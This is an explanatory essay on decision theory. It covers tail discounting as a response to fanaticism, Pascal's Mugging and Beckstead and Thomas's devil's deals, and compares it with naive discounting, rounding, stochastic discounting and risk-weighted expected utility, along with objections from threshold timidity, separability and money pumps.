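# Tail discounting and tiny probabilities of vast value

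## Why would anyone ignore tiny probabilities?

Tail discounting is a rule in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It means ignoring the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and comparing the options by what remains. Philosophers proposed it because, on the standard account of rational choice, a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh any ordinary consideration. Many people find this hard to believe, but the known ways of avoiding it all have drawbacks. The problem matters in practice because some arguments for spending on the far future rather than on people alive today depend on small chances of affecting vast numbers of lives.

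### Expected value and Pascal's Mugging

A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), Kosonen compares a charity that saves one person for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The riskier charity will probably save nobody, but its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so anyone who maximises expected value will give to it. The expected value is also 10 lives for a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people, and for a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. In that last case, a donor who chooses the riskier charity lets one person die and will almost certainly save nobody.

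There are serious arguments for maximising expected value. Over a long run of gambles, the average gain almost certainly ends up close to the expected value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expectation of some numerical score for outcomes, called utility. The long-run argument is the weaker of the two when probabilities are tiny. In her Oxford thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines a world whose inhabitants accept millions of gambles with a combined chance of success of one in a googolplex. Maximising expected utility is overwhelmingly likely to be a bad policy for them, however long they follow it.

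The best-known example of the problem is in Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary notation. Larger threats seem less credible, but Yudkowsky worried that their credibility may not fall fast enough to offset the higher stakes. Formal versions of Occam's razor give higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

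*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the case into a dialogue. The mugger, who has forgotten his gun, offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet 2,000 times over. Pascal declines because he doubts the man has that much money. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, and values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day. The expected gain is 100 happy days, minus the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Every quantity in this case is finite, so a critic can't blame the result on an infinite prize, as one could with Pascal's original wager about belief in God.

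Choices like this can also arise without a mugger. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) discusses an earlier argument by Bostrom about space settlement. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in a trillion trillion would do more good than saving 100,000 lives directly.

### The devil's deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty is not limited to expected value theory. Suppose you are on your deathbed, holding a ticket from God that is good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, and you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a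 ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

Each trade looked good because it reduced your chance of survival by a thousandth and made the life you could win ten times as long. Yet the whole series turned a certain year of life into almost certain death. The problem remains even if a person might reasonably have enough of living. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper for general readers, Francis has each ticket save ten times as many lives instead, which makes it much harder to see what could be wrong with taking one more.

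Beckstead and Thomas generalise the story into a choice between three positions:

- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness: for any finite payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some larger finite payoff such that the tiny chance of it is better than the first payoff for sure.
- Timidity: a slight fall in the probability of a payoff sometimes cannot be made up for by any increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight".
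- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, although A is not better than C.

If timidity is false, then on some definition of a slight fall in probability, say a cut of 0.1% or less, a big enough increase in the payoff always makes up for the cut. For any payoff x, there is then a payoff x₁ such that x₁ with probability 0.999 is better than x for sure, a payoff x₂ such that x₂ with probability 0.999² is better than x₁ with probability 0.999, and so on. Repeated cuts of 0.1% take the probability as close to zero as you like, and about 27,600 of them bring it below one in a trillion. If betterness is transitive, the last prospect in the chain is better than x for sure. Since x could be any payoff and the final probability any number above zero, fanaticism follows.

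The steps in the chain need not get smaller and smaller as they near some critical probability, so the chain need not stall there. Once the probability is close to the critical value, one slight step reaches it and another goes below. The argument does not use expected value, so rejecting expected value theory is not enough to avoid its conclusion.

Some philosophers, most notably Larry Temkin, are willing to give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do so, though they concede their paradox is a fair reason to take the idea more seriously. Most of the debate concerns the other two positions.

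### The case against fanaticism

The intuition that fanaticism is wrong is some evidence against it, but perhaps not much, because people are bad at imagining very large numbers and, in any real case, would also wonder whether the offer was a trick. Fanaticism also has defenders, including Wilkinson, whose *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives are worse. Opponents therefore need more than intuition, and Beckstead and Thomas supply two arguments.

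One argument for ignoring tiny probabilities builds on the St Petersburg game, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize is 2ⁿ units if that happens on toss n. The expected value, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite, although every prize is finite. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble using only fanaticism. For any payoff x₀, fanaticism implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure. Likewise, a 1/4 chance of some x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and in general a 1/2ⁿ chance of some xₙ is better than xₙ₋₁ for sure. Their gamble G offers a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on without end.

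Consider a simpler gamble that pays xₙ in the same circumstances as G does and nothing otherwise. G does at least as well as this gamble in every state of the world, so by the weak half of statewise dominance, G is at least as good. The simpler gamble is better than getting xₙ₋₁ for sure, so G is too. The same reasoning works for every n, so G is better than each of its possible outcomes.

That conflicts with another principle, prospect-outcome dominance, which says that if a prospect is better than every possible outcome of a second prospect, it is better than the second prospect. G would then have to be better than itself, since it is better than each of its possible outcomes. If you had two independent copies of the gamble, you would swap your winnings from the first for the second, whatever you had won, even though the second is no better than the first. A fanatic has to give up one of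 the two principles, and both look about as secure as anything in the subject.

The conflict can also cost money. In Kosonen's example, you hold a St Petersburg gamble with one extra unit added to every prize. Once you know what you have won, you can pay $100 to exchange your prize for a new St Petersburg gamble. As a fanatic you will, because any finite prize is worse than the gamble. Foreseeing this, you pay $50 beforehand to rule out the exchange, which you could have declined for free.

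The other argument concerns infinite payoffs. Suppose one prospect gives a tiny chance p of an infinite payoff, such as endless happy life, and another guarantees a finite payoff x. Fanaticism implies that there is a finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than a guaranteed x. An infinite payoff is better than y, so a chance p of the infinite payoff is at least as good as a chance p of y, and therefore better than a guaranteed x. So any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite payoff.

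In practice this might change less than expected, because whatever gives our descendants a long and flourishing future may also give them the best chance of finding an infinite good, if there is one to find. But the reasons for acting would become very strange. The main reason not to smoke would be that you might live until somebody discovered how to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a distant civilisation that is almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and is right. It could build a utopia, but if its members were fanatics, they would probably put nearly all their resources into research on infinite payoffs for as long as any doubt remained.

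Both arguments use either infinitely many possible outcomes or an infinite payoff, and philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from such cases about finite choices. Still, the arguments make fanaticism less attractive, because it no longer seems to come with a tidy theory.

### Three routes to timidity

Russell points out that fanaticism combines a claim about value with a claim about how to weigh risks. The claim about value is that some things are good enough to justify extreme sacrifices for a tiny chance of achieving them. One can reject either claim. Beckstead and Thomas consider three ways to do so: bounded value, extreme risk aversion and discounting small probabilities.

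Bounded value means there is a ceiling on how good a finite payoff can be. Within expected value theory, this is the only way to avoid preferring tiny chances of vast payoffs to sure things. If value has no ceiling, then for any sure payoff x and any chance p, there is a payoff more than 1/p times as valuable as x, so a chance p of getting it has higher expected value than x. With a ceiling, the devil's later deals stop being worth the risk because 10ⁿ happy years are already nearly as good as any number of happy years could be. Decision theorists are comfortable with the idea, since the usual axioms of expected utility theory already imply that utility is bounded.

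Bounded value is harder to accept in ethics. Further years may eventually add almost nothing to one person's life, but the ten-billionth person saved from a fire does not seem to matter less than the first. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ happy years come very close to the ceiling on value, and compare two bets on a coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Under the ceiling, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years. A ceiling also makes the value of our actions depend on things we cannot affect. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would be a trivial gain. The ceiling also has to be fairly low because, as Kosonen observes, the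 recommendations can still look fanatical with a very high one.

Risk aversion seems a more natural explanation of why someone would turn the devil down, but it blocks fanaticism only if it is so extreme that utility never rises above some ceiling. In expected utility theory, a person is risk-averse if each further unit of payoff adds less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of the payoff, for example, a one-in-a-million chance has to offer more than a trillion times the sure payoff, rather than more than a million times, but some finite payoff is always large enough. If utility does have a ceiling, the example of the extra second of misery applies again.

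Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, the best-defended rival to expected utility theory, represents caution by transforming probabilities and leaves utilities alone. It uses a risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. A chance p of payoff y, and otherwise nothing, has the value r(p)u(y) rather than p × u(y), where u(y) is the utility of y. If r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of one in a trillion, but a mugger can make up for this by offering a million times as much utility. Since r always increases, r(p) is above zero whenever p is, so if utility has no ceiling, a large enough payoff can make r(p)u(y) exceed any given value. To prevent this, r would have to stay at zero, or infinitesimally close to it, for small probabilities, which amounts to discounting them.

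Discounting small probabilities is also the oldest of these ideas. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent his colleague Montmort an early version of the St Petersburg game, played with a die. As a remedy, he proposed in a letter of 20 February 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they might pay (translated by Richard Pulskamp in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, 2013).

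In 1728 Gabriel Cramer sent Bernoulli the rival remedy. He replaced the die with a coin and set the prizes at 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on. He assumed that sums above 2²⁴ coins bring no further pleasure, and found the game to be worth 13 coins. Bernoulli replied that this missed the real reason why no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. He thought such a person has plenty of use for a great fortune but regards winning one as impossible. If the person treats chances of 1/32 or less as zero, the game is worth 2 coins.

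Bernoulli himself saw the objection that nobody can say exactly where a probability becomes small enough to ignore. There is no more reason to count a chance of 1/100 as nothing than a chance of 1/99. Cramer pressed the objection in his reply, saying that he could at least ask himself how much money would be enough for him, but could never determine where a probability becomes zero. Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas proposed as a repaired version of Bernoulli's idea, ignores only the unlikely extremes of a prospect, but anyone who uses it still has to set a threshold.

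## How does tail discounting work, and why ignore only the tails?

### Naive discounting and its failures

The simplest way to act on Bernoulli's proposal is naive discounting, which ignores every outcome whose own probability is below the threshold. You delete those outcomes, scale up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and take the expected value of what is left. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended the idea. Smith thinks it is rationally permissible to discount small probabilities this way, and Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, holds that we should do it whatever the utilities at stake.

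Its supporters have chosen very different thresholds. Kosonen reports that Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, and that Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and he lets others choose their own.

Wherever the threshold is, some prospects have no outcome with a probability above it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you will get x years of happy life, where x is a random number between 0 and 1. Each exact value of x has probability zero, so a naive discounter ignores them all, however low the threshold, and has nothing left to evaluate. Kosonen gives a similar example, in which an ideally sharp dart is thrown at a board where every point is worth a different amount.

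The problem also arises with a finite number of outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a lottery that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number from −1 to some large N. If N is a million, the worst result is losing a dollar and the average is a gain of about $500,000. Yet each result has a probability of about one in a million, so a naive discounter using Buffon's threshold would ignore them all.

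One might instead ignore improbable outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. But Pruss points out that this leaves open whether to start with the smallest prizes, the largest or those in the middle. Cibinel similarly argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to keep.

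The verdict of naive discounting also depends on how a prospect is described. Suppose the devil offers you ten years of happy life with probability 1/2. If that counts as one outcome, its probability is far above the threshold and you should accept. But those ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. If you list them separately, you ignore every one and become indifferent to the offer, which is clearly a mistake.

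Kosonen considers grouping equally good outcomes together. This removes distinctions that don't matter, but the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* notes that every passing second could add a little utility, so even this grouping may be too fine. More elaborate rules ignore an outcome only if it is, say, a thousand times less probable than the most probable one. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, objects that these rules are still too sensitive to small differences that split one probable outcome into many improbable ones.

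Naive discounting also violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some possible state. A free ticket that pays $1,000,000 with a probability below the threshold cannot leave you worse off than having nothing and might make you rich, but a naive discounter is indifferent between the two. An obvious repair is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties, which makes the ticket better.

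Kosonen shows that this repair is not enough. Suppose a computer picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random:

- Prospect A pays $10 on 1 to 50, $100 on 51, and nothing on 52 to 100.
- Prospect B pays $10 on 1 to 49, $100 on 50 and 51, and nothing on 52 to 100.

A and B differ only on 50, where B pays $100 and A pays $10, so B dominates A. Suppose the threshold is 0.03, which is unrealistically high but makes the sums easy, and each dollar is worth one unit of value. The chance of $100 is below 0.03 in both prospects, so naive discounting deletes that prize from each. A is then worth 0.50/0.99 × 10 = $5.05, and B is worth 0.49/0.98 × 10 = $5.00. A scores higher even though it is the worse prospect, and the tie-breaker doesn't apply because the scores are not tied.

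This happens because raising a prize from $10 to $100 replaces an outcome that counts with one that is ignored, so the improvement lowers B's score. Ignoring improbable states of the world instead of outcomes doesn't solve the problem, since Kosonen finds that every version of that rule she considers violates some dominance principle.

### Cutting the same amount from each end

Tail discounting tells us which outcomes to ignore by ranking them. The threshold t can be any probability above zero and below one half, though in practice it would be tiny. To compare prospects, you do the following for each:

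1. Order its outcomes from worst to best.
2. Remove a total probability of t from the bottom and another t from the top. If an outcome straddles one of the cuts, remove only the part of its probability that lies beyond the cut.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2t, so that they add up to 1.
4. Take the expected value of what is left. The prospect with the higher figure is better.
5. If two prospects tie, use the parts you removed to decide between them.

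The remaining outcomes are the normal outcomes. For each, the chance of doing at least as well and the chance of doing at least as badly are both non-negligible. An outcome can be extremely improbable and still be normal, like nearly all the results in Pruss's lottery.

This solves the problem of the random number. With t = 0.01, you ignore lifespans below 0.01 years and above 0.99 years, and the average of the rest is half a year. How finely you describe the devil's offer of ten happy years also no longer matters. However many versions of those years you distinguish, together they have a probability of 0.50 and rank highest. Ignoring the top tail removes 0.01 of probability from them, and rescaling gives (0.50 − 0.01)/0.98 = 0.50, so the offer keeps its full value apart from tiny differences between the versions.

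The rule also avoids the results that made people want to ignore small probabilities. Pascal's chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days lies wholly in the top tail, provided he has no other serious chance of so great a reward, so he keeps his wallet. In the St Petersburg game with prizes of 2ⁿ units, a threshold of 1/1,024 removes every prize above 1,024 units, which makes the game worth about 10 units instead of infinitely many. With a threshold of 1%, someone offered the devil's series of tickets would accept the first 4,602 trades and refuse the next, which would bring the chance of survival below 1%. That person would still have traded a guaranteed year of life for about a 1% chance of a vastly longer life, so the threshold has to be chosen with care.

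For Kosonen's two prospects, with t = 0.03, the calculation is as follows:

| | Nothing | $10 | $100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the cuts | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | $6.00 |
| A, after the cuts | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0 | 4.80/0.94 = $5.11 |
| B, before the cuts | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | $6.90 |
| B, after the cuts | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0 | 4.80/0.94 = $5.11 |

The bottom cut removes 0.03 from the chance of nothing in both prospects. The top cut removes A's whole 0.01 chance of $100 and 0.02 from its chance of $10. It also removes B's whole 0.02 chance of $100 and 0.01 from its chance of $10. What remains is identical, so the prospects tie, and the tie-breaker favours B.

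Tail discounting gets this case right because it removes the same share of probability from the same place in each ranking. Naive discounting removed the top 1% of A and the top 2% of B, so it compared different parts of the two prospects. For the same reason, tail discounting respects stochastic dominance, the principle that a prospect is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. When the outcomes of two such prospects are ranked from worst to best, the dominant prospect is at least as good at every point, so its middle part has at least as high an expected value. If the middle parts tie, the dominant prospect's advantage lies in the tails, which the tie-breaker takes into account.

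Beckstead and Thomas break ties by the expected value of the tails. In the example, A's tails have an average value of $20 and B's have an average value of $35. Kosonen breaks ties by ordinary expected value, without discounting, which is $6.00 for A and $6.90 for B. The two methods agree whenever these expected values are finite, provided that we split the outcomes at the cuts. Ordinary expected value is (1 − 2t) times the average of the middle plus 2t times the average of the tails, so if the middles are equal, only the tails can make a difference.

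The tails count only when options are exactly tied, so a certain loss of even a penny outweighs any possible gain in the tails. But when there is a tie, a tiny chance of a vast payoff can still decide the choice. Kosonen notes that this brings back some of the problems of fanaticism, and suggests that several thresholds might help, with each range of probabilities taking priority over all lower ranges.

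### The link to risk-weighted utility

The rule can also be written in the form of Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. For a prospect with several outcomes, begin with the utility of the worst. Then go up the ranking one outcome at a time. At each step, add the increase in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the total is ordinary expected utility. Leaving ties aside, tail discounting uses these weights:

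- r(p) = 0 if p is at most t.
- r(p) = (p − t)/(1 − 2t) if p is between t and 1 − t.
- r(p) = 1 if p is at least 1 − t.

In the example, both prospects give a 0.51 chance of at least $10. This first step gets a weight of (0.51 − 0.03)/0.94, or about 0.511, so it contributes $5.11. The next step, from $10 to $100, adds nothing because its probability is below the threshold in both prospects (0.01 in A and 0.02 in B).

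To include the tie-breaker, Beckstead and Thomas let r rise very slightly at both ends instead of staying flat. For p up to t, they set r(p) equal to p times an infinitesimal, a number above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. No finite payoff multiplied by this weight can outweigh an ordinary difference in the middle, but it can break a tie. Buchak's theory lets r take only ordinary numerical values, so tail discounting is an extreme extension of it.

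This connection gives tail discounting some support that naive discounting lacks. In Buchak's theory, weighting outcomes by their place in the ranking expresses a person's attitude to risk. Defenders of tail discounting can borrow some of the arguments for allowing such attitudes when they reply to the objection that an outcome's rank may seem an odd reason to give it more or less weight.

The rule also satisfies the theory's most important axioms, including dominance and a restricted relative of Independence, one of the four axioms behind expected utility theory. Under the restricted axiom, if two prospects give the same outcome when some event occurs, replacing that shared outcome with another should not change which prospect is better, so long as all the prospects involved rank the states of the world in the same order. Tail discounting also satisfies an axiom that, roughly, requires comparisons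 between differences in utility to be consistent across prospects that rank the states in the same order.

This support is limited, though. In Buchak's theory, risk-averse people give extra weight to a prospect's relatively bad outcomes. A tail discounter refuses long shots, as a very cautious person would, but also ignores small chances of disaster, as a very bold person would, so neither caution nor boldness explains both behaviours. Tarsney observes that Buchak, Beckstead and Thomas, and Kosonen all discuss versions of tail discounting without endorsing it.

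### Rounding the tails and stochastic discounting

Tarsney also describes a version that rounds extreme outcomes instead of removing them. If the threshold is 0.01%, you treat any outcome better than the one at the 99.99th percentile of a prospect as if it were only as good as that one. You treat any outcome worse than the one at the 0.01st percentile as if it were only as bad as that one. Pruss proposed this method for the lottery.

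In a post the next day, *More on discounting small probabilities* (2022), Pruss showed that changing the probabilities and leaving the outcomes alone can give the same results. The chance of getting at least a certain amount counts as 0 if it is below the threshold, counts as 1 if it is above 1 minus the threshold, and otherwise stays the same. This method also fits the form of Buchak's theory, with weights that jump at the threshold.

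Rounding gives both of Kosonen's prospects a value of $5.10, so they tie again. But the choice between rounding and removal can matter a great deal for probabilities just above the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, for example, a 1.1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 11 lives under rounding. The outcome at the cut is also 1,000 people saved, so rounding the best 1% to that outcome changes nothing. Removing the tails leaves only 0.1 percentage points of the chance, so the prospect is worth 0.001/0.98 × 1,000, or about one life. At a probability of 0.9%, both methods make it worth nothing. Removal therefore reduces a prospect's value smoothly to zero as its probability falls to the threshold, while rounding keeps the full value until the threshold and then drops it to zero.

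Kosonen's stochastic discounting is a form of rounding that treats good and bad outcomes separately. It needs a neutral point on the scale of value, with positive outcomes above it and negative outcomes below. For the positive outcomes, you start at the neutral point and go up, multiplying each gain in utility by the chance of getting at least that much. You stop when the chance falls below the threshold. You do the same downwards for the negative outcomes and add the two totals. Kosonen's two prospects are each worth $5.10 by this method, and ordinary expected value again breaks the tie in favour of B.

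The neutral point can change which small chances count. Kosonen considers a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining $10, and compares it with a certain gain of $1. The threshold is 2%, and the neutral point is having no money. If you start with nothing, you have only a 1% chance of falling below the neutral point, so you ignore the loss. The gamble is then worth $9.90, which is more than the certain $1, so you take it.

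If you start with $2,000, even the loss leaves you with $1,000, which is a positive outcome. You are certain to have at least that much, and you have a 99% chance of $1,010 more. The gamble is therefore worth $1,000 + 0.99 × $1,010 = $1,999.90. Taking the certain dollar would leave you with $2,001, so you refuse the gamble. Kosonen also describes a version that measures gains and losses from the status quo and so does not need a neutral point. Tail discounting doesn't need one either. With the same threshold, it removes the 1% chance of the loss whether you start with nothing or with $2,000, so you take the gamble in both cases.

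## What does tail discounting cost?

Like any timid rule, tail discounting sometimes lets a slight fall in the probability of a payoff outweigh any increase in its size. This happens at the threshold, and the rule has odd implications on both sides of it. Other problems arise because the rule ranks all of a prospect's possible outcomes together. An outcome's rank can depend on things you cannot affect, and it can change when a gamble becomes part of a larger one.

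### Just below the threshold

Beckstead and Thomas call the first problem threshold timidity. Suppose you could create 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold. Tail discounting ranks this below creating a single good life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher, because the chance of 10⁸⁰ lives lies wholly in the top tail, while a small part of the chance of one life remains in the middle. It also implies that you should prefer a risk of 10⁸⁰ miserable lives to a very slightly higher risk of one, if the threshold falls between the two probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas think this is untenable.

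They also describe a raffle in which drawing the golden ticket sets off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A new mechanism would save 10,000 lives but has a 1% chance of failing, in which case it would save 999. The new mechanism seems much better, but tail discounting favours the old one if the threshold is t and the chance of drawing the golden ticket is 1.005t. The chance of saving 10,000 lives is then about 0.995t, so all of it falls in the top tail, along with part of the chance of saving 999. With either mechanism, a probability of 0.005t remains in the middle, where the old mechanism saves 1,000 lives and the new one saves 999.

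One reply is that not much is at stake near the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a 2025 essay, argues that if prospects with a given probability are worthless, those with almost that probability should be almost worthless. It recommends a discount that grows smoothly as the probability falls, and says that preferring anything above the threshold to anything below it is then "more of a feature than a bug". Tail discounting already works this way, because removing the tails reduces a prospect's value gradually to zero. Near the threshold, a chance of creating one life is worth almost nothing, so preferring it to a chance you consider worthless is less alarming. But if you had to choose, you would still take the chance of creating one life over the chance of creating 10⁸⁰.

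### Just above the threshold

A smooth discount also does little to rule out long shots above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.00001 and there is no limit to how valuable a payoff can be. A 0.000011 chance of a payoff has a weight of about 0.000001, so the bet is better than any given sure thing if its payoff is slightly more than a million times as valuable as that sure thing. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a bet with a probability of 0.000011 is almost as objectionable as one with a probability of 0.00001.

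With this threshold, you would accept 11,507 of the devil's trades and end up with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of living 10¹¹⁵⁰⁷ years. Raising the threshold makes you stop sooner, but it also makes you ignore more serious dangers. With a threshold of 10%, you would still make 2,301 trades, and you would ignore a 10% chance of dying except to break ties. No threshold seems to exclude all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

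Beckstead and Thomas credit Martin Peterson with a possible reply, which is that it is vague which long shots are objectionable, so perhaps the threshold should be vague too. This is a good answer to Cramer's complaint that nobody can say exactly where a probability becomes negligible, since we use plenty of words, such as "bald", without knowing exactly where they stop applying. It helps less with the verdicts themselves. If the threshold lies somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, you would still accept more than 9,200 trades at every precise value in that range. At every value, some chance of one life would also rank above a nearly equal chance of 10⁸⁰ lives, and vagueness only means that we can't say which two chances these are.

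### Distant galaxies and ancient history

Tail discounting can also make a choice depend on parts of the world that the choice does not affect. Beckstead and Thomas show that all timid theories have this problem. To see how it arises here, suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁵, and there is a 10⁻⁵ chance that a distant galaxy contains 1,000 happy people. You can't affect that galaxy, but you can choose between two projects nearby. The small project creates 1,000 happy people with probability 10⁻¹⁸. The large project creates 10¹⁵ happy people, and it succeeds in exactly the cases where the distant galaxy is inhabited. The total numbers of happy people are:

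| | Probability 10⁻⁵ | Probability 10⁻¹⁸ | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Small project | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Large project | 10¹⁵ + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The large project would create a trillion times as many people and is ten trillion times as likely to succeed. If the distant galaxy were certainly empty, both projects would fall wholly in the top tail, and the tie-breaker would favour the large one. With the galaxy included, the small project raises the chance of there being at least 1,000 people to just above the threshold, so it has a tiny positive value. The large project still has none, so tail discounting ranks the small one higher.

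Only uncertainty about distant places matters here. If you knew exactly how many people lived in the other galaxy, adding them to every outcome would not change how the outcomes rank. In this respect tail discounting does better than a ceiling on value, which makes even known facts about the past relevant.

Uncertainty can also lead someone who follows tail discounting to pay Pascal's mugger. Kosonen points out that the mugger's reward is not in the top tail if you already have a non-negligible chance of something at least as good. Suppose Pascal thinks he has a 10% chance of a reward in heaven worth 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The mugger's offer slightly increases his total chance of getting that much, and the increase counts in full because it falls in the middle of the ranking. It is worth about 90 happy days to Pascal, far more than the contents of his wallet, so he pays.

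A baseline version of tail discounting avoids this. For each state of the world, you work out how much better or worse than the status quo an act would make things, and then remove the tails from the distribution of those differences. Pascal's chance of heaven is part of the status quo, so he refuses the mugger. It also favours the large project over the small one. But, as Hayden Wilkinson has argued, the baseline version must violate stochastic dominance in some cases.

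The argument uses separability, the principle that adding the same background prospect to two options never changes which is better. If fanaticism is false, some safe gain is no worse than some long shot, however large the long shot's payoff. Suppose the background prospect is your uncertainty about how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley, and that this uncertainty is extremely wide. The safe gain always increases the total, but only slightly, so it rarely decides whether the total reaches any particular level. The long shot rarely succeeds, but when it does it lifts the total past almost any level. If the background uncertainty is wide enough and the payoff large enough, the long shot gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level. Stochastic dominance then implies that the long shot plus the background is better than the safe gain plus the background. Separability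 implies that the long shot is also better on its own, which contradicts the assumption. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must therefore give up separability or stochastic dominance.

Ordinary tail discounting satisfies stochastic dominance, so it sometimes ranks the long shot higher because you don't know what happened in the Indus Valley. Yet you can be sure that if you learned exactly what happened there, you would no longer think the long shot was better, whatever you learned. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

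Russell has the best reply, which is that fanatics can't keep separability either. Let gamble W be a St Petersburg game with people as prizes, so that it creates 2ⁿ happy people if the first heads comes on toss n. A separate bonus coin is used for two other gambles:

- X creates one person if the bonus coin lands heads, and one fewer than twice W's number if it lands tails.
- Y does the same with heads and tails reversed.

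X has a 1/2 chance of creating one person, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. These are W's probabilities, but with one person fewer at each, so W is better than X by stochastic dominance, and better than Y for the same reason. By separability, W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy should together be better than X here and Y there. But however the coins land, X and Y together create exactly as many people as the two copies of W. If only the number of happy people matters, separability and stochastic dominance therefore contradict each other.

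A fanatic can instead accept a weaker separability principle that covers only prospects with finitely many outcomes. This principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and strong enough for Beckstead and Thomas's version of the argument against timidity. Russell suspects that any reason to believe the weaker principle is also a reason to believe the full one. Wilkinson (2023) argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of such an argument can still be justified. Even if Russell is right, tail discounting seems worse on this count, because it violates separability in the simple three-column case above and not only in gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

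### Independence and the money pump

Tail discounting also violates Independence, the axiom that if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B when the alternative is the same. In Kosonen's example, the threshold is 0.01, A is a certainty of getting nothing, and B is a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. The rule sensibly prefers A. Now suppose you have a 2% chance of facing A or B, and otherwise get $1:

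| | Lose $1,000,000 | Nothing | Win $1 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With A, before the cuts | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | $0.98 |
| With A, after the cuts | 0 | 0.01 | 0.97 | $0.99 |
| With B, before the cuts | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | −$9,999.01 |
| With B, after the cuts | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | $1.00 |

The package with B is now better. The coin toss has a 50% chance of a ruinous loss, but within the package that chance is only 1%, so it is discarded with the bottom tail. The chance of getting nothing from A is 2%, and half of that remains after the tail is discarded. The size of the loss makes no difference, so the package with B would still be better if you stood to lose a trillion dollars.

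This lets someone take money from you. Suppose you own the package with B and don't yet know whether you will face the coin toss. A dealer offers to exchange it for a package that is identical except that it pays one cent less in every case. If you decline and then face the coin toss, the dealer will let you give up your package, free of charge, and receive nothing in return.

You can predict that you would accept the free swap, because A is better than B. If you decline the first offer, you will therefore end up with the package containing A, which is worth slightly less than $0.99. The package with B is still worth $0.99 after you pay the cent, so you pay to avoid being offered the swap. But you could have declined both offers and kept the original package for free, which would have left you a cent better off whatever happened.

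The baseline version avoids this problem if the package you already own counts as the status quo. Kosonen notes that the problem returns if someone has only just offered you the package.

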